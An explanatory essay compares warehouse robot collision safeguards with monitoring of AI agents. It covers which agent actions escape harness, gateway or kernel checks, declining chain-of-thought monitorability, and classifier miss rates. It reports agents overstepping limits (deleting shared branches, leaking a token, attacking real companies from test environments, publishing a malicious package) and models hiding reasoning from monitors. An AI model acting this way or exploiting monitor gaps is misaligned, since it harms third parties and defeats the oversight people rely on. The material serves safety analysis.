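One company usually chooses a warehouse's robots, cameras and wireless network, so the owner avoids the road authority's problem of cars that can't receive a warning. The main dispute in warehouses is whether detecting a person earlier with a ceiling camera makes up for the delay in warning the robot and the risk that the radio link fails.

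### From fences to onboard detection

Amazon's older warehouse robots, which came from its purchase of the robot maker Kiva, steered by barcode stickers on the floor and worked in caged-off spaces, according to Automated Warehouse's *A decade after acquiring Kiva, Amazon unveils its first AMR*. They had little need to detect people because the cages kept people out of their way. A fence works without any response delay and doesn't depend on a radio link. But someone still has to go inside when an item falls off a shelf. Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* that sites often shut the robots down while a worker clears an obstacle, which holds up production.

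Amazon found ways to stop fewer robots when workers enter the robots' area. At first, workers marked out the squares of floor where they would be, and the traffic software sent robots around them. Amazon then developed a vest with built-in sensors. An Amazon executive quoted by ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, said the vest let robots detect a person from farther away. Fortune (2019) described a worker in Connecticut who wore one to enter the fenced area. The nearest robots halted, and the others slowed down or changed route. Amazon says 25 to 30 people on one shift at a California site wear the vest.

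The vest is an environment-side safeguard because it stays in the building when the robots change. It can protect someone a robot's own sensors would miss, but only if that person is wearing it, so the fence is still needed to keep out everyone without a vest.

In 2022 Amazon introduced Proteus, a wheeled robot that moves carts of packages. *The Amazon robots are here* (Mui, 2022) reports that Proteus, unlike earlier models, does not have to stay in a caged-off area. Amazon says that Proteus detects and avoids objects itself. A visitor without a vest can now get the same protection as a trained worker, as long as the robot's sensors have a clear view.

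### The protective distance

Safety engineers calculate how far a person must be from a machine for it to stop in time. ISO 13855, from the International Organization for Standardization, gives the general method for positioning scanners and similar devices. ISO 10218-2:2025 covers industrial robots, mostly fixed arms, and uses the same reasoning for robots that slow or stop as people approach. The arithmetic also works for a robot on wheels. With constant speeds until braking starts, and without the safety margins, the rule is:

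S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + d_s

- S is the protective distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact.
- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the response time, from the moment the person comes into the sensor's view until the brakes start to act.
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking until the robot is still.
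- d_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.

The first term is the distance the person walks during the response and the braking, and the second is the distance the robot travels at full speed during the response.

The full rule adds three margins. One allows for how far someone can reach towards the robot before the sensor responds, which can be around a metre for a scanner that detects only ankles. The other two allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

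As an illustration, let a person walk at 1.6 m/s straight towards a robot that is approaching at 1.5 m/s and can stop in 1.0 second over 0.75 metres. An onboard scanner with a response time of 0.1 seconds needs this distance:

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 1.0) + 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 2.66 metres

A ceiling camera that sends its warning over Wi-Fi, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, needs more:

S = 1.6 × (0.3 + 1.0) + 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 3.28 metres

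The scanner's figure is realistic. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) lists a safety scanner that responds in 0.067 seconds and several robots with speeds of 1.5 to 2 m/s.

The camera's extra 0.2 seconds add 0.62 metres, because the person and the robot are closing at 3.1 m/s. Most of the distance is needed because the robot takes a second to stop, which would require 2.35 metres even with no sensor delay. If the brakes slow the robot at the same rate from any speed, an owner could make up for the camera's extra delay by reducing the robot's speed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s. A trip at full speed would then take 25% longer.

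### A person behind a rack

The formula applies from the moment the sensor has a clear line of sight to the person. If the same person walks out from behind a rack, the robot's scanner may not detect them until they are 1.5 metres away. The robot can't stop in time, because the scanner would have to detect them at least 2.66 metres away. A faster scanner wouldn't solve this, since the required distance would be 2.35 metres even with an instant response.

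A ceiling camera may have had the person in view from 5 metres away. The camera system needs only 3.28 metres to stop the robot, which leaves 1.72 metres to spare. In this case, the system could take 0.85 seconds to respond, more than eight times as long as the scanner, and still prevent the collision.

The camera has this advantage only if its software treats someone behind a rack as a reason to slow down or stop. Many people who walk behind racks never step into the aisle, so a cautious system will stop robots unnecessarily, and a less cautious one will react later and lose some of the advantage. The owner could also do without the camera and have the robots pass the end of each rack at 0.9 m/s, a speed at which the scanner needs just under 1.5 metres. That might be acceptable in a building with a few blind corners but might slow the work too much in one with a corner every ten metres.

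### Detection and delay in a real hallway

Yang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments*, compared laser sensors on the ceiling of a hallway with the same type of sensor on a robot moving among eight pedestrians. Both used the same detection thresholds. At 7.5 metres from the robot, the onboard sensors missed more than 40% of the people, mainly because other people were in the way, while the ceiling sensors missed almost nobody.

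Within 3 metres of the robot, the onboard system lost track of someone 37 times, or 2.8 times a minute, compared with four times for the ceiling system. The onboard gaps most often lasted between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a 0.4-second gap begins just as a person comes within range, the response time rises from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds and the protective distance grows to 3.90 metres, which is more than the ceiling camera needs in the example.

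These gaps are probably less dangerous than they appear from that calculation. When one pedestrian hides another, the robot should stop for the nearer one anyway. The detector that Yang and colleagues tested also needed a minimum number of laser points to detect a person, whereas a safety scanner stops the robot for any object in its protective zone, without identifying it.

Yang and colleagues measured delays on 14 outdoor sensor units. Processing the sensor data took 52 milliseconds on average, and sending the result to a central computer took 28 milliseconds over a 5G phone network. Over local Wi-Fi, sending took only 2 milliseconds, for a total of 54. These delays are shorter than the 0.3 seconds in the example partly because the measurement ends when the data reaches the central computer. With ten images a second, a person may also appear just after one image and go unrecorded for almost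 0.1 seconds. The computer then has to choose a response and send it to the robot, and the robot has to apply its brakes.

Software can compensate for part of a known delay. When a message arrives late, Yang and colleagues' system estimates where each tracked person has moved in the meantime. With delays of up to 200 milliseconds, position errors stayed at about 8 centimetres. Farrell and colleagues' controller similarly allows for the robot's own motion by planning each command for the moment it will take effect. Neither method helps much with someone who has just come into view or who suddenly turns towards the robot.

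### Volvo's factory robots

Brorsson and colleagues describe six Volvo robots that rely on ceiling cameras as they carry mufflers to the assembly line in a truck factory. They make up to 130 deliveries a day, each a 150-metre drive among pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. Volvo left out onboard cameras and LiDAR to make the robots simpler and cheaper. Fifteen ceiling cameras, most of them about 8 metres up, cover the whole area. Volvo could add robots without adding cameras, but a larger area would need more cameras.

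Each camera sends two streams of images by cable to a local computer cluster. A neural network uses the first stream, of ten small images a second, to mark each 5-centimetre square of floor as free or occupied. The software uses the second stream, of one large image a second, to locate a printed marker on each robot and calculate the robot's position. Between these fixes, the robot estimates its movement from how far its motors have turned. At 1.5 m/s it would travel 1.5 metres between fixes, so a 5% error from slipping wheels would make its estimate wrong by 7.5 centimetres. The margins that the simplified formula leaves out are meant to cover errors like this.

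When something blocks the path, the robots slow down or stop rather than steer around it. In an emergency they rely on their short-range radar and bumper. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s with a response time of 0.1 seconds needs 0.90 metres to stop if a person is standing still, and 2.66 metres if the person is walking towards it. A short-range sensor could therefore be good enough for a person standing still but not for one walking towards the robot. Brorsson and colleagues don't give the radar's range, the robots' stopping times or the delay between camera and brakes, so the formula can't be used to work out how large a gap these robots need.

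Two months after the trial, four operators and four truck drivers who had worked closely with the robots filled in a questionnaire and gave interviews. Overall, they rated safety as unsatisfactory. The drivers found the robots hard to see, were often unsure what a robot was doing, and worried about collisions. The operators generally felt safe but doubted that the robots would detect obstacles such as forklifts.

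Eight interviews are enough to reveal common problems, since a complaint shared by one worker in five has an 83% chance of coming up in a random group of eight. But they can't provide an accident rate, and workers can feel unsafe without being at high risk. The study also had no comparison group working with robots that carry their own scanners. A forklift driver may find any low robot hard to see. The recommendations, which included more visible robots, better training and clearer traffic rules, would make sense for either design.

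### When the link drops

Volvo's robots receive their instructions over the factory's Wi-Fi using UDP, a protocol that doesn't confirm delivery. Machinery and vehicles can interfere with the signal, and a moving robot has to switch between access points. Brorsson and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are highly sensitive to delays and lost connections, but they don't explain what the robots do when the Wi-Fi drops.

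A robot that stops only when ordered to will keep going if the order never arrives. Engineers can avoid this by having the outside system repeatedly send permission to move. The robot brakes if no new permission arrives within a set time. A wheeled robot can therefore stop safely when the link is lost, but the wait adds to the response time.

If the last permission was based on an image 0.2 seconds old and the robot waits another 0.5 seconds before braking, a person may have been in the camera's view for 0.7 seconds by the time it brakes. The protective distance is then 4.52 metres. An owner who planned for 3.28 metres, assuming the link works, would have left too little space if it failed.

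A shorter wait reduces the protective distance but makes robots stop for harmless delays. In the 5G tests by Yang and colleagues, fewer than one message in 10,000 took longer than 200 milliseconds. At ten messages a second, each robot could still get three or four late messages an hour, and a fleet of 100 could get up to 360. Stopping only after two or three messages in a row are missing would prevent most of these stops, but every extra tenth of a second adds 0.31 metres to the protective distance.

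### What the machine itself must carry

ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires each vehicle to have emergency stop controls and brakes that engage if the power fails. Where a vehicle shares space with people, it must detect anyone in its path and stop before hitting them. The rules are less strict in closed-off zones that only authorised people may enter, so a fenced site can use simpler vehicles.

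A site can add a ceiling camera to a robot's onboard protection but can't replace that protection with the camera. Requiring onboard protection is a sensible minimum because the robot can still brake when the network is down. It doesn't solve the problem of the rack, since a scanner can meet ISO 3691-4 and still be unable to see around a corner. Volvo's design also keeps emergency braking on board, although Brorsson and colleagues don't state whether the robots comply with the standard.

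### A robot that can fall over

A wheeled robot stays upright when it loses power, but a two-legged robot may fall. The third generation of Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics that lifts plastic bins, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. This introduced a new hazard, because a communication fault could make Digit fall, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*.

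Agility then added an onboard safety controller, a separate industrial computer that intervenes if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company also gave Digit a controlled stop, which brings the robot to rest before its power cuts out and works even if the robot loses its connection. Agility still didn't think this was enough to protect people nearby, so it kept every Digit at customers' sites behind physical barriers.

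Barriers limit how many robots a site can hold. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those measurements are in feet, the enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. Its onboard sensors detect people, and it can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. According to Claims Journal, legged humanoids are still less predictable than wheeled robots and a bigger risk near people. In November, MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) described Digit 5 as still in development, while the current Digit was moving bins at a warehouse in Georgia. Standards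 bodies are still writing the safety rules for robots that have to balance. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that they expected to finish the international standard within four years.

### Injuries and near misses

Neither Volvo's trial nor Agility's record shows whether outside or onboard detection leads to fewer injuries. Brorsson and colleagues give no injury counts. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its earlier robots had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence of how safely Digit can work beside people. Even 65,000 injury-free hours without barriers would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one injury per 22,000 hours.

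Amazon's move from fences to Proteus wouldn't provide a clean comparison either, because Proteus does a different job in a different part of the building. A site's total injury count also includes much more than collisions. Fortune reported that warehouse robots had brought new injuries and stress for workers. An injury such as back strain from keeping up with the robots doesn't depend on how quickly they stop.

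A warehouse with both kinds of safeguard could collect better evidence by recording, each time a robot brakes for a person, which safeguard reacted first and how close the person was. Near misses are much more common than injuries, so staff at one busy site might learn within months how often the ceiling camera gave a useful early warning, and how often the robot's own scanner had to act because the camera's warning came late or not at all.

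## Which actions of an AI agent a monitor can check, and what it can know about them

An AI agent acts through requests, commands and network connections that take different routes through a computer, and a safeguard can check only those that pass the point where it is installed. Nobody can find the gaps by walking around, as a warehouse owner can with a ceiling camera's blind spots. Engineers who prefer checks deep in the operating system argue that a safeguard is useless against actions that never reach it. Those who prefer checks close to the model reply that nobody can judge an action without knowing what it is for. Both are right, because the position that covers the most actions also has the least information about them.

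### One tool call, from the model to the file

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise last month's sales. To read a file called /data/r.txt, the model writes a tool call that gives the tool's name, read_file, and the file's location. The harness sends the request to a tool server, possibly through a gateway. The tool server is an ordinary program, so it needs the operating system's kernel to open the file. The harness, the gateway or the kernel can block the request before the kernel opens the file.

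A check in the harness has the most information, including the tool's name, the file's location and the session so far. A gateway receives the tool's name, the file's location and some technical details about the request, but not the conversation. The kernel receives only a request to open /data/r.txt, made by a process that another process started. Its record doesn't include the tool's name, the session or any of the file's contents.

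The kernel would therefore make the same record whether the agent read the file because of a planted instruction or because the user asked it to. A nightly backup program would leave a very similar record, because the kernel handles calls from every program on the machine. Toyoda and colleagues, who compare the positions using a similar call, count this as a further drawback, since an investigator must first work out which entries belong to the agent.

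No program can open a file or a network connection without the kernel. If the agent starts a program that opens a file itself, there may be no tool call for the gateway to read, but the kernel still handles the request.

### Fifteen paths and eight positions

Toyoda and colleagues use guardscope to compare eight positions for safeguards, based on systems already in use, across the 15 paths by which an agent can act. The first position is no safeguard. They worked out the result for each pair of path and position on paper. A path counts as checked if it crosses the safeguard, and as blocked if something outside the rules, such as a network filter, stops it. For some pairs, the result depends on how the customer configures the system.

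Number of paths in each category, according to this analysis:

| Position of the safeguard | Checked | Blocked without a check | Depends on set-up | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway and network filter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, and network filter | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
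| Harness's checks and gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Rule engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel position completely misses only one path, for tools whose effects stay in the harness's own memory, so this gap is fairly harmless. Five paths escape every position above the kernel. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining the higher positions adds information but no coverage. For example, adding a gateway to the harness's checks leaves the number of checked paths at five, although a reviewer can then read both the harness's record of a call and the request it sent.

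That conclusion is sound for those five paths but less so for some of the others. The analysis treats two kinds of action as dependent on set-up when a gateway is used alone, but as unchecked when the harness has its own checks as well. Traffic still passes through the gateway after the harness has examined it, so a careful customer could probably still check both kinds. A network filter would also block a path that the harness's checks miss. By the same analysis, a system with a gateway, harness checks and a network filter would check five paths, block one, leave four dependent on set-up and leave five unchecked. That is fewer than the nine previously unchecked, but no arrangement above the kernel can reduce the number further.

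Each path counts once, however often an agent uses it. An agent may send thousands of requests along one path and none along another, so 13 of 15 paths may not amount to 87% of actions. The total of 15 also depends partly on judgement. Toyoda and colleagues settled on it after exchanging draft lists with two AI models, and another team might merge two paths or split one.

### What real products checked

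Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 actions through each position. These actions use only four of the 15 paths. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight include writing a file, starting a program and connecting directly to the network. The framework replayed the same actions through a real harness each time, so no language model took part. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the framework compared the sensor's records with the safeguard's log.

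Together, the harness's own checks and a gateway from Microsoft's agent governance toolkit checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, a tool that enforces rules from the kernel, checked none of the tool calls and all but one of the other eight actions, missing a network action. Of the seven actions it checked, it allowed six and stopped one by killing a program as it started.

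This is much less than the 13 of 15 paths in the analysis might suggest. A kernel tool attaches to the kernel at selected points, called hooks, and examines only what passes through them. ActPlane's hooks didn't cover the tool calls, and it missed the network action because of a documented gap. The analysis gives the most that any tool could check from the kernel, whereas the run tested an early version of one tool.

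Between them, the two systems would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together. This supports their advice to pair a check in the harness with one in the kernel. But ActPlane has to run on the same machine as the agent, and it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. Most of the systems they classified are gateways or sit in the harness, so few customers are likely to have such a pair today.

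Only the analysis supports the results for the other 11 paths and every result that depends on set-up. Toyoda and colleagues compared two real harnesses only with a plain gateway, where the counts matched exactly. "Checked" means only that an action crossed the safeguard, so a set of rules that allowed everything would get the same coverage score as a good one.

### Reading the model's reasoning

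Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. By reading it, an outside monitor such as a provider's classifier can follow part of what happens inside the agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements, in which the monitoring model reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

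A model's reasoning can show the purpose of an action, which a kernel record doesn't. If the model writes that it is opening the sales file because a web page told it to, the monitor can compare that with the user's request. The monitor also gets this evidence before the action takes any of the 15 paths. But the monitor can't use the reasoning to follow what a program does after the agent starts it.

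*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm. It may fail because it is too weak, because it colludes with the model it is watching, or because that model evades it. Even if each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 77% of the time.

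### How much the reasoning adds

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures it by multiplying the share of bad behaviour that a monitor flags by the share of acceptable behaviour that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of bad behaviour and leaves alone 95% of acceptable behaviour scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it leaves no acceptable behaviour alone.

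The paper used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor on a broad set of tests. It found that in practical settings, reading a model's reasoning worked better than watching its actions alone. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The leading models of the time were generally monitorable, though not perfectly.

More recent evidence suggests that this advantage is shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative:

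- Solving problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor nothing to read.
- Controlling what the reasoning contains, which could let a model leave out the incriminating part.

The first ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes to its architecture. The second can improve with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. Developers use most of these methods to make models more capable, so OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, and neither directly measures how much a monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the actions.

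In March 2026, OpenAI reported that no leading model it tested could control its written reasoning more than 15.4% of the time, and that further training after the initial stage reduced this control. The November study, however, found that some kinds of later training can increase it. Both results may be right for the models and methods tested, but the March result is no longer a good reason for confidence about newer models.

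One of those newer models, GPT-6 Astra, has already scored lower. Its system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that its reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year monitoring models' reasoning will very probably be unable to do its present job, and criticises OpenAI for having no promising replacement. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction lets models do more without writing their reasoning down, and asks all the leading companies to publish how the two are related in their models.

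AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the institute's own tests of models before release. It reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In these tests, recent models also got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones, so watching actions alone is not a safe fallback either. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

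Developers may be able to slow the decline by training models to reason more informatively. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward based on how much a model's reasoning reveals about its own output, which requires no monitor and no examples labelled as good or bad. Rewarding a model when a monitor finds nothing wrong with its reasoning is risky, because the model can learn to hide its plans instead of dropping them. The paper's method improved monitorability in all three models it was tested on. Their reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training against a monitor. These results are encouraging, but reasoning that predicts an answer well could still leave out why the model gives it. The method would also have to work on the largest models, where developers may be reluctant to accept any loss of performance.

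### The error rates of one action classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode in which AI classifiers approve or refuse these actions instead. Auto mode falls between using a sandbox, which is safer but which someone has to configure for each new capability, and turning off the prompts, which takes no effort but is unsafe in most situations.

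Anthropic built it with mistakes in mind where an agent takes more initiative than its user intended, and keeps an internal log of such cases. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. All three were overeager attempts to finish a job, so a check for hostile behaviour alone could easily have missed them.

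The classifier works in two stages, and the second reconsiders what the first has flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 300 harmless tool calls, the first stage alone would stop about 25 of them, and both stages together would stop about one. The second stage clears most of the actions that the first one flags, including some harmful ones. If an agent made 10,000 harmless calls and ten overeager ones, adding the second stage would, on average, prevent 810 false alarms and let through one more overeager action. That trade-off is good when the agent is editing a student's project but doubtful when it has access to a live database.

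The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It is also unclear whether the classifier does better than a person. Users' high approval rate doesn't show that they do worse, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate experiment in which auto mode did much worse. The experiment placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other to make the boundary hard to judge. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, a miss rate of 81.0%, and stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. This is a secondary account, and another Claude model first judged each action, though people verified its judgements. The contrast with 17% is still believable because the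 cases were deliberately ambiguous. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports a similar spread for a single monitor, which missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks depending on how the testers generated them.

A customer therefore can't learn much from a miss rate without a description of the test cases. This now matters in practice to Claude Code's users, because Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company would also stop charging those customers for the extra text that the classifier processes, a charge that had given them a small reason not to use the check.

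### Holding an action or reviewing it later

Auto mode holds each action until the classifier has decided. A company can instead let actions go ahead and review them afterwards, or do some of each. The choice depends first on whether someone can undo the damage. An engineer can often restore a deleted code branch from another copy. A leaked access token can't be made secret again, but the company can limit the harm by cancelling it quickly. A faulty change to a live database may corrupt new records every minute, so a review an hour later could come too late.

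Checking each action before it runs also slows the agent. If an agent makes 300 tool calls in an afternoon, a classifier that takes one second per call would add five minutes, and a thorough investigation that takes two minutes per call would add ten hours. The company could run the same investigation after each call without slowing the agent, but an agent that acts every ten seconds would take another 12 actions before the first result arrived.

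Reviewing later also gives the reviewer more evidence, as postponing a decision does for KAIROS. The reviewer can see whether the agent put a file's contents in a summary or sent them to a stranger. With the whole session available, the reviewer is also more likely to notice a harmful plan whose steps each look acceptable on their own.

Review can tolerate more false alarms than a gate can, because a false alarm at a gate stops the user's work, while one sent to a reviewer only adds an unnecessary review. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier raises 850 false alarms in 10,000 calls, which would be irritating in a gate, but another AI model could review those cases at modest cost. The first stage also misses fewer harmful calls than the two stages combined. A company could block the calls that both stages flag and send the rest of the first stage's alarms for review.

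*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several levels of review that OpenAI uses for its internal agents. The first level consists of activation probes, which check the numbers a model computes internally for warning signs. Probes are useful partly because they don't depend on what the model writes. The next levels are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a response from people. This arrangement can reserve the slowest and most expensive checks for a few cases, but a harmful action that the first level misses may never reach the others.

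### Combining coverage and detection

A customer who wants to know how much harm gets through needs both kinds of measurement. If a safeguard gets to check a share *c* of an agent's harmful actions, and misses a share *m* of those, its overall miss rate is:

1 − c × (1 − m)

If every harmful action reaches a classifier with a 17% miss rate, 17% of them go undetected. If only half reach it, 58.5% go undetected. Halving the classifier's miss rate would then lower that figure only to about 54%, while sending three-quarters of the harmful actions through the classifier would lower it to about 38%. A company in this position should usually extend coverage first, then improve the classifier once nearly all actions pass through it.

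Neither guardscope nor Anthropic's tests measure *c*. Guardscope counts paths but not how often harmful actions use them, and Anthropic's tests measure the classifier's decisions only on actions that have already reached it.

Outside assessors have begun to treat a monitor's coverage and its judgement as separate questions. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose requiring a developer to support separate claims that its monitors run everywhere it uses agents internally and that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Even a monitor with wide coverage and good judgement prevents nothing if nobody reads its alarms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would also have assessors check whether anyone reviews the alarms and passes serious ones on.

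Such assessments need access that outsiders rarely get. Charnock and colleagues describe a first trial in March 2026, when one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the monitoring Anthropic was using internally and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic could not have learned what its monitors missed from its records of what they caught. The trial couldn't estimate the system's overall miss rate, because one person examined only part of it.

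## Whether the two kinds of safeguard fail at the same time

Suppose a model's trained refusals and a gateway each miss one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, the gateway catches nine-tenths of what the model lets through, and one harmful action in 100 succeeds. If both miss the same actions, one in ten still succeeds, as it would without the gateway. The case for using both therefore depends on how close to independent their misses are in practice.

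### The arithmetic of two misses

Let p and q be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses. It is zero when a miss by one safeguard tells you nothing about the other, and positive when their misses tend to coincide. The chance that both miss the same harmful action is:

pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the chance that both safeguards miss a harmful action if they are independent. The second is the extra chance from their tendency to miss together. With both miss rates at 10%, the total is 1% when ρ = 0 and 3.7% when ρ = 0.3. When ρ = 0.3, the second safeguard catches only 63% of the harmful actions the first one misses, although it catches 90% of harmful actions overall.

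Correlation matters more as safeguards improve. If both miss rates fall from 10% to 1%, independent safeguards let through 1 harmful action in 10,000, while a pair with ρ = 0.3 lets through about 31. The same improvement therefore cuts double misses a hundredfold for independent safeguards but only about twelvefold for the correlated pair.

### Common causes

In a common-cause failure, one fault or circumstance defeats several safeguards at once. If a robot with its own camera works under a ceiling camera, dirt on one lens doesn't affect the other, but both cameras stop detecting people if the lights go out. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it would complement the ceiling camera better than a second camera would. An attacker can also be the common cause, for example by finding text that fools both a model and its monitor, or by taking over the gateway.

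Misses can coincide without any such event, even when separate teams build the safeguards, because some harmful actions are hard for anyone to recognise. Suppose a tenth of attacks are hard to recognise, and each of two safeguards misses 60% of those and 4.4% of the rest. Each then misses about 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both safeguards miss about 3.8% of all attacks, almost four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks.

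### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have long duplicated hardware, because two parts seldom wear out at the same time. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, this reasoning doesn't automatically apply to software, whose faults come from its design. N-version programming is meant to address this: several people write the same program separately, and the versions run side by side and vote, so two correct versions can outvote a faulty one.

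*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million tests, according to Ganssle. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in a million tests.

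*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several of them failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

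The original conclusion was limited to the one problem the programmers had to solve. A second version is still useful, since a 3.7% chance that both versions miss is much better than a 10% chance that a single version does. But the result means an engineer can't estimate how often both safeguards will miss by multiplying their miss rates just because different people built them.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify the assumption of independent failures at the reliability life-critical software needs. Even a modest target, such as 95% confidence that both safeguards miss the same attack less than once in 10,000 attacks, would require about 30,000 test attacks without a double miss. The Simplex architecture avoids much of this difficulty by relying on a backup simple enough to verify.

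The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program, because language models have made programs cheap to write. The versions may be less varied than they look if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. In a public collection of results from 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second public collection, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

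Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A monitor from a rival supplier may therefore share more of the system's mistakes than the customer expects, and this overlap could grow as models improve.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of ρ, which also depends on how often both models are wrong. They do apply to a monitor that checks an agent's answer against its own. In 1,000 cases where both are wrong, such a monitor would accept about 600 wrong answers, compared with 333 if the errors were random. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

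Performance on exam questions is only a rough guide to performance as a monitor. A monitor may not need to solve the agent's problem to notice that the agent is sending a password to a stranger. But when it has to judge whether a complicated action is reasonable, a monitor that uses a model similar to the agent's may well make the same error as the agent.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had broken into real organisations' systems. In most of these tests, a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. OpenAI's disclosure came first, on 21 July, and prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

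| Developer and model | Boundary that failed | What the model did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, an internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Isolated test environment, through unknown flaws in a shared service | Hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, though some refused | Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Test environment left open to the internet | Tried to quit, then attacked a third party that it took for part of the exercise | Anthropic, in August |
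| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Same | Recognised a real company but assumed it was a permitted target | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Dismissed signs that the internet was real and published a malicious software package | The software repository removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic found the run in July |
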